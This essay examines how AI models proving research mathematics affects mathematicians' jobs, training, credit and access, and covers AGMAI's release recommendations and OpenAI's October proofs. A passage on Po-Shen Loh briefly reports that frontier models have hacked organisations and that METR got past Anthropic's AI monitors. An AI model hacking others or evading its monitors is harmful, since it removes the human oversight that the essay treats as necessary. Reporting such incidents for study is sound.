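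The effect on jobs depends on how many finished projects somebody will pay for. A department that completes 40 of these projects a year needs 400 weeks of work. If AI produced the proofs instantly and they needed no extra checking, the same 40 projects would take 160 weeks, and the department could employ 60% fewer people. It would have to complete 100 projects a year to keep everyone busy. If the AI output were harder to use, so that checking and writing took twice as long, 50 projects would be enough and fewer jobs would be at risk.

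Yossi Matias, the head of Google Research, has argued that the world would need fewer researchers only if they had already answered almost all the major questions (Buntz, 2025, *Google on how AI will extend researchers*). He is surely right that plenty of questions remain, but that does not show that anyone will pay people to answer them. Even if the department finds the money for 100 projects, everyone in it will be checking and writing, including some who were hired because they were good at proofs.

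### What scientists report

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, the scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

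The gap between 41% and 25% is too large to be chance if the 637 were a random sample and all of them answered the question. A growing backlog is harder to interpret. Suppose a laboratory can test eight hypotheses a year and AI raises the number it thinks of from 10 to 20. The backlog then grows by 12 a year instead of 2, even though the laboratory tests as many as before. The extra hypotheses help only if its scientists can tell which eight of the 20 are most promising. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI co-scientist, told Buntz that the constraint was already shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones to run.

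The scientists estimated the hours saved themselves, and people can easily forget to subtract the time they spent correcting a draft. Two of the three organisations behind the study also belong to a company that sells AI. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a less encouraging global survey from 2025, in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work, up from 37% the year before. Only 27% thought they had adequate training, and only 22% of the American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work. Scientists may therefore be adopting AI because their careers reward speed and volume, even when they doubt that it improves their research.

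### What researchers have measured

Publication records do not depend on scientists' memories. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% fall in the range of topics scientists collectively studied and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another's work. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data.

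The difference in output probably overstates how much AI helped its users, since well-funded and ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing of topics is harder to explain by who adopts AI, but it may not apply to the newest models, because most of the papers predate any AI that could do research-level mathematics. OpenAI's October results covered many fields, and a company that can try thousands of problems has less reason to stay in fields with plenty of data.

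Evidence about hiring and skills is weaker. Buntz (2026), in *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools*, reports that 47% of 150 scientists worried that AI would reduce learning and career opportunities at entry level. 40% thought it could reduce demand for senior expertise, but only 17% worried about losing their own job. Sapio sells laboratory software, and it surveyed people who already had jobs. Graduates who had failed to find one might have answered differently. Economists could measure the effect on hiring by comparing appointments in fields where AI does much of the work with appointments in similar fields where it does little. A university could measure the effect on skills by randomly assigning students to work with or without AI for a year and then testing all of them without it.

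Readers should also ignore a once widely discussed study that Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT posted in November 2024, which seemed to measure how AI affected scientists at work. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the truth of the research, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

### Why students need problems they can solve

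Fengli Xu, one of the researchers behind the study of 41.3 million papers, sometimes asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, would help with their research. Few people raise a hand. When he offers them a junior PhD student instead, perhaps 80% to 90% do, he told sciencenews.dk (*Using AI gives researchers a career boost*). An AI that works like a junior student is therefore very useful to a professor, but it also competes with actual students, who do that work partly to become professors.

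A good problem for a doctoral student is hard enough to teach something but easy enough to finish. Solving it gives the student new skills and demonstrates them to future employers. If an AI solves the problem first, the student can still learn from it, much as Gowers learned from a problem Euler had already solved, but may have no new result to show employers. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, said in The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt.

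AI is most likely to overtake students on long projects. If an AI has a 30% chance each year of solving a given problem, a student who needs three years has a 34% chance of solving it first (0.7³), while one who needs six months has an 84% chance. Supervisors who want to protect their students will therefore tend to give them shorter problems, and students may get less practice at staying with a difficult problem.

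### Julia Stadlmann's record

Twin primes are prime numbers that differ by two, such as 17 and 19. Mathematicians believe there are infinitely many such pairs but cannot prove it. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved a weaker statement, that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. Others reduced this bound to 246 by the following year, and it stayed there for 12 years.

Stadlmann, a young mathematician, spent about two years combining earlier techniques, and in the summer of 2026 she lowered the bound to 240. She released the result at the end of August, partly because of reports that OpenAI might be working on a similar question. Within three days, researchers at the company Axiom Math fed her ideas into their automated theorem prover and reached 212. OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to reach 186 while working on a related problem about large gaps between primes. Chip.pl's *Człowiek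 ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) also reports that mathematicians judged 212 to be close to what Stadlmann could have achieved herself with more time and computing power.

According to a Mathstodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026), Stadlmann did not use AI, and her improvement was small because the novelty lay in her technique, and perhaps because she was in a hurry. Her six points are only a tenth of the total fall from 246 to 186, but Axiom Math's result depended on her idea.

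This looks like complementarity for the study of prime numbers, because a machine quickly took Stadlmann's new method further, but it looks more like displacement for her career. A mathematician who invents a method can usually expect to write the next paper or two applying it, or to give those applications to students, but Axiom Math completed the obvious next step in three days. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* reported that Terence Tao was relieved she had published before the problem was "contaminated", but feared for the future of his discipline. If she had delayed publication to push her own bound lower, she might have lost the credit for the method too.

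### Changing the doctorate

If a student's papers no longer show what the student can do, examiners need other evidence. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that graduate programmes and hiring committees rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work. They want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" centred on priority and publication records. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao and others also want stronger oral defences and more human-centred training. At a Stanford symposium in the spring, Tao had similarly suggested judging a proof by whether "someone can give a talk about it and take questions" (*Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, The Stanford Daily, 2026).

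Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October and recommended changes that departments could adopt at once. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) asks departments to value independent proofs and partial progress even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. That would help a student in Stadlmann's position who published a week too late. Departments would also give credit for turning AI-generated proofs into readable mathematics, and might let job applicants leave future plans out of their research statements so that they don't have to reveal good ideas to people with faster AI systems.

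These proposals support one another. A committee that gives credit for an independent proof must check that the student did not take it from a model, and an hour of questions is a good way to do that. But three examiners who spend an hour with each of 200 applicants need 600 hours between them. They could examine a shortlist of 20 in 60 hours, but they would probably draw up the shortlist by reading papers, which is the practice they wanted to change. Harvard CMSA acknowledges that the reforms may temporarily burden faculty.

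An oral examination also shows only what a student has learned, not how the next student should learn it. Etingof and Gerovitch suggest research laboratories in which groups think together and check AI output carefully. Jon Keating of Oxford wonders whether mathematics will become like particle physics, where hundreds of researchers collaborate to understand a result. A student in such a group would see more mathematics than one working alone, but might never have to get past a dead end without help.

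Expectations alone may cause some of the harm. Etingof and Gerovitch report that some young people are already reconsidering careers in mathematics. Nestor Guillen of New York University told the Guardian he suspected AI companies of promoting talk of replacement to raise their valuations. Whether or not he is right about their motives, students who believe that talk and leave the field will not be there to do the new work.

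### Tao's separate roads

In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao compares AI in mathematics to the arrival of the car. Cars clogged streets built for walking, and the highways that followed brought sprawl and pollution. In this comparison, the old streets are journals, conferences, citations and mentoring. A person who proves a theorem slowly also gains expertise, discovers new directions and records instructive dead ends, but a machine that goes straight from hypothesis to proof leaves most of this out. Tao thinks training AI to write publishable papers is like modifying cars for narrow streets. He would build something separate for machines, such as large sets of challenges with computer-checked solutions, or libraries of rough machine proofs that people then refine.

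By October he was calling for a "Math 2.0" for a world in which proofs are abundant. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, Brune and van Erven (2026) take up his idea that journals, careers and PhD programmes all developed when proofs were scarce.

People could probably do the refining if someone paid them. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* puts OpenAI's October release at 722 papers, some of which the company has since withdrawn. If each paper needed the four weeks of checking and writing in the earlier example, 63 mathematicians could finish them in a year of 46 working weeks. If companies released that many papers every month, keeping up would take about 750 mathematicians.

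Tao's comparison with roads is less convincing on competition. A car on a highway does not stop anyone from walking to the same town, but a theorem in a machine library is no longer an open problem, and journals mostly want new theorems. Human and machine mathematics also overlap more than the comparison suggests, since Axiom Math began with a paper that Stadlmann had written for other people. Tao's plan needs journals and departments to reward people for reaching results that a machine has already reached, as the Harvard group recommends.

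Tao would be wrong about the division if mathematicians left most of the rough proofs unrefined, or if fewer of them trained and published even where the separate libraries existed. He would also be wrong if models learned to write proofs that other mathematicians could easily read, teach and build on, since people would then have little left to refine. In his March interview with Patel, he expected hybrids of humans and AI to dominate mathematics for much longer. OpenAI later said that its team contributed no meaningful mathematics to the Navier–Stokes proof, which counts against that expectation.

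### The Academy's division by task

Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences published a plan in October. In its announcement, quoted by Tao (2026) in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, the Academy says that as AI takes over technical work, people would identify promising questions, provide key ideas, assess how reliable AI results are, develop understanding and put discoveries to use. The Academy's priorities are education and skills, independent verification, access to AI, research assessment, publication and infrastructure.

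AI already does some of the tasks that the Academy assigns to people. If OpenAI's account of its Euler result is right, at least some key ideas now come from machines. *TheoPhysEval* showed that models can also help assess results. But Leo de Moura, a co-founder of Lean, told the Stanford symposium that people would still have to check whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

Choosing questions is the most important of these tasks to test because so much of the Academy's case depends on it. Mathematicians could mix questions from models with questions from colleagues, hide who proposed each one, and have experts rank them. Five years later, they could check which questions had led to further work. If the models' questions did as well as the colleagues', people would no longer be essential for choosing them. Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI may become better than people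 at this. They expect society to need mathematicians anyway, because the point of finding truths is to expand human knowledge, so their argument would still hold if the test refuted the Academy's.

Most of the Academy's priorities would still make sense if machines chose the research questions, because the country would still want independent verification and well-educated citizens. Education and research assessment are the priorities that depend most on the forecast, because a university that trains people to pose questions needs to know whether anyone will want their questions in ten years.

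### Loh's shortage of experts

Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, expects AI to create more skilled jobs than there are people to fill them. *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (Loh, 2026) starts from the axiom that humans should help humanity flourish. Loh observes that no species has ever handed control of its future to a much less capable one, so people must keep control of AI. Nobody fully understands how frontier models work, and some have already hacked other organisations, so every point at which AI could do serious damage, from banking to drinking water, needs a human expert in charge. There are far more such points than experts, so AI companies will either slow down until people can keep up or be forced to by disasters at points without an expert.

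Loh shows at most that society needs these experts, and employers do not always pay for what society needs. Suppose an expert costs $150,000 a year and eliminates a 1% annual chance of a disaster that would cost the company $10 million and everyone else another $10 million. The expert is worth $200,000 a year to society but only $100,000 to the company, so the company will not hire one. The jobs Loh describes would then appear only if a law required them or made the company pay for the harm it did to others.

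If less capable species cannot control more capable ones, as Loh observes, it is also unclear why an expert at a control point would succeed. Loh quotes Geoffrey Hinton's one exception, a baby that controls its mother, but the baby does not do this through expertise. Companies may also prefer to have AI monitor AI, which is cheaper and which OpenAI and Anthropic already do. METR's success in getting past Anthropic's monitors suggests that people are still needed for now.

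The forecast is less comforting for mathematicians than it sounds, because someone who understands water treatment may be more useful at a waterworks than a number theorist. Loh thinks people committed to humanity must also steer mathematical research itself, but a few hundred of them might be enough.

Loh would be wrong if banks, hospitals and laboratories adopted AI without employing more experts to oversee it, and if those with few experts had no more accidents than the rest. Higher pay for experts would not be enough to prove him right, because pay would also rise if demand stayed the same and fewer students trained. Fewer might train if AI solves the problems they would have learned on.

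## How should a company release results that nobody yet understands?

A company that publishes a proof nobody understands leaves the work of understanding it to others. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, the mathematician Henry Cohn describes this as technical debt, a term from programming. Programmers take on technical debt when they write code that works but is hard to follow, because someone will later have to spend time untangling it.

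Cohn argues that an answer is worth little without understanding, because people who lack understanding often ask the wrong question and get an answer that doesn't help them. Mathematicians have to work through an idea, not just read about it, to understand it deeply, so even a well-explained discovery demands a lot of effort from everyone who wants to use it. Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three whole numbers related by a + b = c. Even if the proof is correct, it has had less influence than such a result should because other mathematicians have been unable to understand it fully.

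Cohn objects that models solve problems much better than they explain the solutions. Their proofs may be correct and contain new ideas, but many are so cluttered with calculations and needless complications that he calls them "math slop". Mathematicians can write early drafts that are as bad, but they try to tidy them before anyone else has to read them. Tidying a machine's proof is slow, unpleasant work that earns less credit than making the discovery. Cohn does not mind someone else solving a problem first. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving one that he had worked on for years, and he considers that a gain for himself as well, because her solution opened up new work for him.

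Suppose tidying a proof takes five working days, and each reader of the untidy version loses two days. If the company skips the tidying, it saves five days, but 20 readers would lose 40 days between them. Two readers would lose only four, which is less than the tidying would have taken. A company with hundreds of proofs should therefore start by tidying the ones that many people will want to read.

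### The advisory group

OpenAI had heard similar advice before its largest releases. It met about 40 mathematicians in August 2026, according to the French report *OpenAI met une nouvelle fois en colère la communauté des mathématiciens*. Bryna Kra recalls that the mathematicians urged the company to publish papers explaining its results instead of announcing them in blog posts or tweets. She thinks OpenAI did not follow the advice.

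OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, announced that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had also solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* later noted that OpenAI had not said which problems or when it would publish the proofs. Without that information, mathematicians in the middle of a project could not tell whether to carry on.

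The announcement also introduced AGMAI. According to AGMAI, OpenAI had approached some of its members about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to create an independent group instead, and invited the others. Five of the nine members work at least partly in the United States: Edward Witten and Camillo De Lellis at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Melanie Matchett Wood at Harvard, Ravi Vakil at Stanford and Nikhil Srivastava at Berkeley. The other four, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, François Charles and Ulrike Tillmann, work in Europe. The Institute for Advanced Study hosts the group, which offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly.

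Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* that OpenAI said its advisory group would review emerging results, help assess their significance and advise on how to publish them. Members may therefore learn about results before the public does, which could put them in an awkward position. A member who knows that a problem has been solved can stop working on it but may have to let a colleague continue. The group has no power over what the company does, and Rai reported that it would not advise OpenAI on how quickly to advance its internal research.

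The group's origins led to speculation about its independence, and Hairer (2026) responded in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. He wrote that OpenAI had not contacted all nine members, that nobody else took part in their conversations, and that none of them was paid. They had accepted confidentiality requirements but had signed nothing else that limited what they could say in public or whom they could consult.

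Refusing payment does not remove every tie. Gowers, for example, has had free use of some of OpenAI's models. The group also needs OpenAI to tell it what an unreleased model has done, so, like METR, it has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Hairer concedes that nine people cannot be a representative sample of mathematicians, and that whatever they recommend will upset many of their colleagues. All nine work at well-known institutions, and none is a student or postdoc. To hear from others, AGMAI ran a survey and received more than 600 replies. It says its recommendations have the support of "a clear plurality", which could be fewer than half. People with strong opinions were probably also more likely to reply.

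In a comment on Hairer's post, another mathematician, Jerome Buzzi, questioned whether advising companies was useful at all. He wrote that the companies could have hired academics if they had wanted to meet academic standards. Hairer expects the companies to put their own spin on the advice and knows that they can ignore it. But he had joined other mathematicians in demanding that the companies address these problems, and he thought it would be hypocritical to refuse to talk when a company asked how. A refusal would also have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites.

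### The request to stop

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The rest advises companies that continue anyway. The request came eight days after the announcement that the group would not advise on the pace of OpenAI's research, though its members had kept the right to give unsolicited advice.

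If companies complied, they could no longer overtake mathematicians with a tool that the mathematicians lack, though the wider question of access would remain. But a problem that an internal model could solve would stay open until the company released the model or somebody else solved it. The company would also lose a way to measure progress. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI says it expanded its tests on open problems after its models had nearly reached the top score on its existing mathematics benchmarks. A company could instead test its models on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, as First Proof does, but it would need a steady supply of them.

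OpenAI has not accepted the request. Its release on 6 October does not by itself show this, because it already had more than 100 solutions when AGMAI published its advice. But the company said it would keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express.

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, accused OpenAI of ignoring the central point of its own advisers' statement. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the association said, according to *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* in The Indian Express. The association called the publication of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Better citations or clearer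 proofs would not satisfy people who think the company should not have done the work.

### Papers that somebody understands

If a mathematician fully understands a result, AGMAI recommends that they follow the profession's existing customs by posting a preprint, submitting the paper to a journal and giving talks about it. Readers then know who is responsible for any mistakes and whom to question. The main drawback for the company is delay, because its mathematicians have to learn each proof thoroughly before they publish it, and experts can take months or years to review a major result.

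Meta described work of this kind a few days before OpenAI's release. It said its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians write six papers solving five open problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). The mathematicians used an ordinary public chat window, so their work also complied with the request to avoid closed models. But studying OpenAI's hundreds of proofs this carefully would take a large staff.

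A company could try to avoid AGMAI's longer list of duties for unexplained papers by naming an employee who has only a rough grasp of the proof. The talks help guard against this, because an audience of specialists would soon notice.

### What OpenAI released in October

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on GitHub on 6 October and grouped them into 372 families. A family can include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, so neither figure is a count of solved problems, although ETV Bharat's headline presents 372 as one. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, a Czech report that draws on the *New York Times*, gives 377 results. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, wrote of more than 350 findings. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts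 on 7 October after somebody found a sign error in a proof, which left 719.

Mediafax reported in *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* that AGMAI had advised OpenAI on the release but said its involvement did not validate the results. AGMAI called publication a first step in understanding the work. OpenAI had only a week between AGMAI's written recommendations and the release, which may explain some of the gaps.

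### Credit and readable proofs

AGMAI wants companies to search the literature for ideas related to each proof and to cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas by itself. A search protects earlier researchers' credit and shows readers which parts of a proof are new. This problem arose in August with one of OpenAI's ten results, which concerned soficity, the question of whether permutations of finite sets can approximate every infinite group. Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent papers showed people had still been making progress on the question. In his view, OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit the ideas from those papers in their own paper, but the company's publicity ignored them.

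A literature search cannot find ideas that nobody has published, so it would not settle Tristan Buckmaster's question about whether OpenAI's models learned from their users' unfinished work.

AGMAI also asks companies to have a model rewrite each proof as an ordinary mathematical paper, with a friendly introduction, precise statements and standard terminology. It acknowledges that today's models may not write as well as a good mathematician, but says companies should do what they can before passing the work to others. Neither the search nor the rewrite need take much computing. If they took as much as OpenAI's average result, they would add about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking to each result, less than half a working day for one reader.

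The October release fell well short on this point. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the proof. He said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". His colleague, who wrote the article, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and got a reply that described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Readers who cannot follow a proof and have no computer-checked version of it have no good way to tell which model is wrong.

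This is one opinion of one paper, and other papers may be clearer. People edited the write-up of the best-known result, on the Riemann zeta function, for readability. But OpenAI seems to accept the general criticism, since it has promised better citations, explanations and presentation in future releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

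### An independent home for the papers

AGMAI asks companies to deposit their papers in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls. Each paper would have a permanent identifier for others to cite, and the repository would record every change. A company then could not quietly replace a faulty proof or remove the whole collection. A repository where readers can comment would be especially useful because the first person to find a mistake could warn everyone else. The repository's staff would have to cope with hundreds of papers arriving at once, and AGMAI does not say who should pay them.

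OpenAI met the requirement to record changes, but not the one for independence, because it controls the repository. It keeps earlier versions public and has published rules for revising and citing the papers. It says it is still looking into alternatives hosted by the mathematical community.

AGMAI also wants companies to stop using mathematical results to market their models. OpenAI did better in October, when it published its proofs, than in September, when it advertised more than 100 solutions without showing any of them. It is harder to say whether publishing the proofs was also marketing. Sam Altman called the release the start of "a new era of discovery", and Information Age pointed out that impressive mathematics could help OpenAI's planned stock market launch. A company that publishes hundreds of new theorems will almost inevitably attract attention, but it can leave out claims about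 its products.

### How the model found the proofs

AGMAI wants every result to come with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. Other researchers could judge from these details whether the same approach might work on their own problems. They could also see from the prompts how much help the model had, since a prompt that suggests a method may contain the most important idea in the proof.

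OpenAI published estimates of the computing used, but summarised the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families and did not name the model. Naming it would be almost no burden to OpenAI, and would let mathematicians know later whether the product they are paying for is the one that found these proofs.

Reports conflict about whether OpenAI published the prompts. International Business Times, citing Scientific American, wrote that it had not, but Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) quotes a line telling the model to solve each problem fully even if it is "open". At least part of one prompt was therefore public. It may have been the main prompt, because nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. If so, OpenAI could have met most of this request by publishing one page. The work on the zeta function was among the exceptions, so its prompts would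 show more about how much people contributed.

Companies have a better reason to withhold detailed reasoning, which could help a rival train a competing model. AGMAI therefore accepts a summary instead, but asks for one with every result.

### Formal proofs

AGMAI asks companies to formalise their proofs as far as possible, so that readers know the logic holds before they spend weeks trying to understand it. The formal version should come with a challenge file, which states the theorem separately so that a program can check that the proof establishes exactly that statement. AGMAI would also like data linking each step of the written proof to the corresponding formal one. A mathematician stuck on a sentence could look up exactly what it meant.

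Formalising a proof takes extra computing and can delay its release. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, formalisation added about a fifth to the time the agents spent finding the proof. If the delay would be unacceptable, AGMAI asks companies to state clearly what they have and have not formalised. For example, a formal proof might assume a standard theorem instead of including a formal proof of it.

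Techno-Science reported that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection had a formal version. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors, and it did withdraw three manuscripts that had no formal proofs. It revised 14 more to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs, so within days of the release it had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2.4%. The share with errors could be higher, because specialists had hardly begun to read them.

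The physicist Rikab Gambhir mocked the release in *Why are we even doing all this?* (Gambhir, 2026), another guest post on Tao's blog. He compared the release to Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which contains every possible book and therefore every correct proof and every wrong one. The comparison is unfair to the formalised results, which a reader can trust without searching through wrong ones. But Gambhir also complains that OpenAI has handed the unprestigious work of understanding its proofs to the mathematical community, and this complaint applies even to the formalised results.

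### Counting the failures

When a company releases many results together, AGMAI wants a document explaining how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* made a similar point about the August results, saying that buying only the winning lottery ticket is very different from spending €5,000 on tickets to get it.

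OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 families answered one of them, the model succeeded on 9.3%. OpenAI's three-hour average covers only the results it found. If the failed attempts took equally long, the company used about 32 hours of computing for each family (4,000 × 3 ÷ 372).

The rate of 9.3% is less useful than it looks, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, and because the 4,000 problems presumably varied in difficulty. Suppose the model solved 30% of 1,000 fairly easy problems and 2.4% of the other 3,000, which were hard. That would be 300 easy problems and 72 hard ones, the same total of 372. The overall rate would badly mislead a mathematician with a hard problem, which is why AGMAI asks about problems of comparable difficulty.

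OpenAI has given only a general explanation of how it chose the problems. After its models mastered competition mathematics, it built new tests from unsolved problems in the hardest areas of research. That explains why it used open problems, but the company hasn't said why it picked these 4,000 or whether it knew that anyone was close to solving them. A fuller account might embarrass the company, but it would take little work if the company kept a list before the tests began.

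### Paying for understanding

Finally, AGMAI recommends that the company help pay for people to understand the unexplained results. The amount should depend on how important and complex the results are. Existing nonprofit institutions with experience awarding grants would decide who gets the money, rather than AGMAI or the company, because AGMAI thinks mathematicians should direct this work themselves.

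The zeta function result shows why this work can be worth paying for even after the answer has lost its importance. In October, OpenAI's model proved that the function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who had done this would have won an instant Fields Medal. A month later, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the full Riemann hypothesis, which implies OpenAI's result. Any further use mathematicians have for OpenAI's proof will be for its methods, which they can use only if somebody understands them.

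Writing up the whole collection need not be enormously expensive. If the 63 mathematicians who could do it in a year cost $150,000 each, the total would be about $9.5 million, less than the roughly $15 million that OpenAI's September work on the Millennium Prize problems would have cost at public prices.

OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI results. This partly follows AGMAI's advice about funding, but a company that funds a conference can still influence the topics and speakers unless it lets someone else choose them.

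Anthropic has reportedly paid mathematicians to write up its models' results. This puts the cost on the company that created the work, and should leave at least one person able to answer questions about each proof. Tao objects that the company then chooses the authors. Whoever writes the first readable account decides which earlier work to emphasise, and may be the one others cite and invite to speak. If companies chose all the authors, young mathematicians would have a reason to avoid criticising them.

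Under AGMAI's proposal, a nonprofit would select the mathematicians, who could be the same people doing the same work for the same pay. This would be slower, because a grant committee may need months to make a choice that a company could make in a day. A company could avoid most of that delay by paying into a fund before its next release, so that the nonprofit could choose the mathematicians in advance.

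## Who should get to use the strongest models for research?

When a few companies own the best instrument in a field, they decide who can compete in it. OpenAI's October results came from a model that the public could not use, so a mathematician working on one of the same problems could not have matched the company's effort at any price. According to The Indian Express, AGMAI warned that research using internal models risks creating a two-tier system in which companies outpace everyone else. AGMAI also said that companies would help mathematics more if they gave all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models, according to a summary by the mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026), who liked its September recommendations.

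Equal access would also largely answer AGMAI's objection to companies testing advanced problems on closed models, since mathematicians would then have the same tools.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, and that many criticised AI companies' secrecy. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, feared that companies would eventually hoard knowledge behind paywalls, so that people could understand research only by paying for a chatbot. Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026), which credits The Observer for its account, says he accepted that intellectual property deserves protection and that some secrets are legitimate, such as a way to break the encryption that protects online commerce. But he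 found it deeply objectionable for private bodies to own fundamental knowledge, and asked why they should decide who gets these tools. The meeting produced no joint statement and set no date for further talks with the companies.

OpenAI put its October proofs online for free, so Bridson's paywall does not yet apply to them. But if a proof is so hard to read that people need a model to explain it, they may still have to pay to understand it.

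### Price and permission

Mathematicians need only money to use most released models, and the price is often low. First Proof's October run of GPT-6 Astra on ten problems cost $36, and mathematicians wrote six papers with help from Meta's Muse Spark through an ordinary chat window. A university or a grant can pay for work like this.

Researchers need the developer's permission to use an unreleased model, however much they can pay. Some released models, such as Mythos 5.1, also require permission. Scholarly Futures' *Frontier models, transparency and trust* predicts that nearly all coming discoveries in mathematics and the life sciences will come from private labs and the researchers who have access to them.

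Even a short head start can determine who solves a problem first. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours, so a company that used a model for four weeks before releasing it could complete seven efforts of that length in a row. Cheaper access after the release would come too late for anyone else working on those problems.

Some mathematicians do not want access. The Leiden Declaration warns that if hiring and funding come to favour the use of AI, they will leave out people who are "unwilling to use technologies controlled by organizations whose values they do not share", as quoted in The Indian Express's *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. Harvard CMSA recommends that the profession keep creating ways to contribute that do not depend on AI, and these would be needed even if models were shared fairly.

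### Four ways to allocate access

| Method | Who decides | Who misses out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for chosen experts | The company | Researchers whom the company does not know or favour | Little, since the group is small |
| Grants through an independent foundation | The foundation, within limits set by donors | Unsuccessful applicants and anyone in an ineligible country | $15 million for the Simons Foundation's programme |
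| Peer-reviewed time on a shared facility | A committee of scientists | People with low-ranked proposals, or who will not reveal their ideas | The computing, plus many hours of reviewers' time |
| Public computing with open-weight models | A public body or a group of universities | Researchers outside the group, and those who need a frontier model | $6 million for one two-year call in New York State |

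A company can arrange early access in a day and choose experts who are likely to notice mistakes. OpenAI did something similar in October with a proof rather than a model. It said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a "shepherding committee" of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

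A committee of five experts may miss what a larger group would find. Within a month of OpenAI publishing its Navier–Stokes proof, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the computer-checked version did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the computer-checked version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Nobody outside the committee could check the Yang–Mills proof in this way.

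Invitations also favour people with connections. In a blog post, *Getting Access*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit relayed a report that a small, secret group of American theoretical physicists was arranging preferred access to models and computing from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group had reportedly formed a committee to consider admitting theorists from other countries, and hoped to eventually open the arrangement to many more people. This is hearsay, and any pilot scheme has to start with someone, but physicists who had never heard of the group could not have asked to join it.

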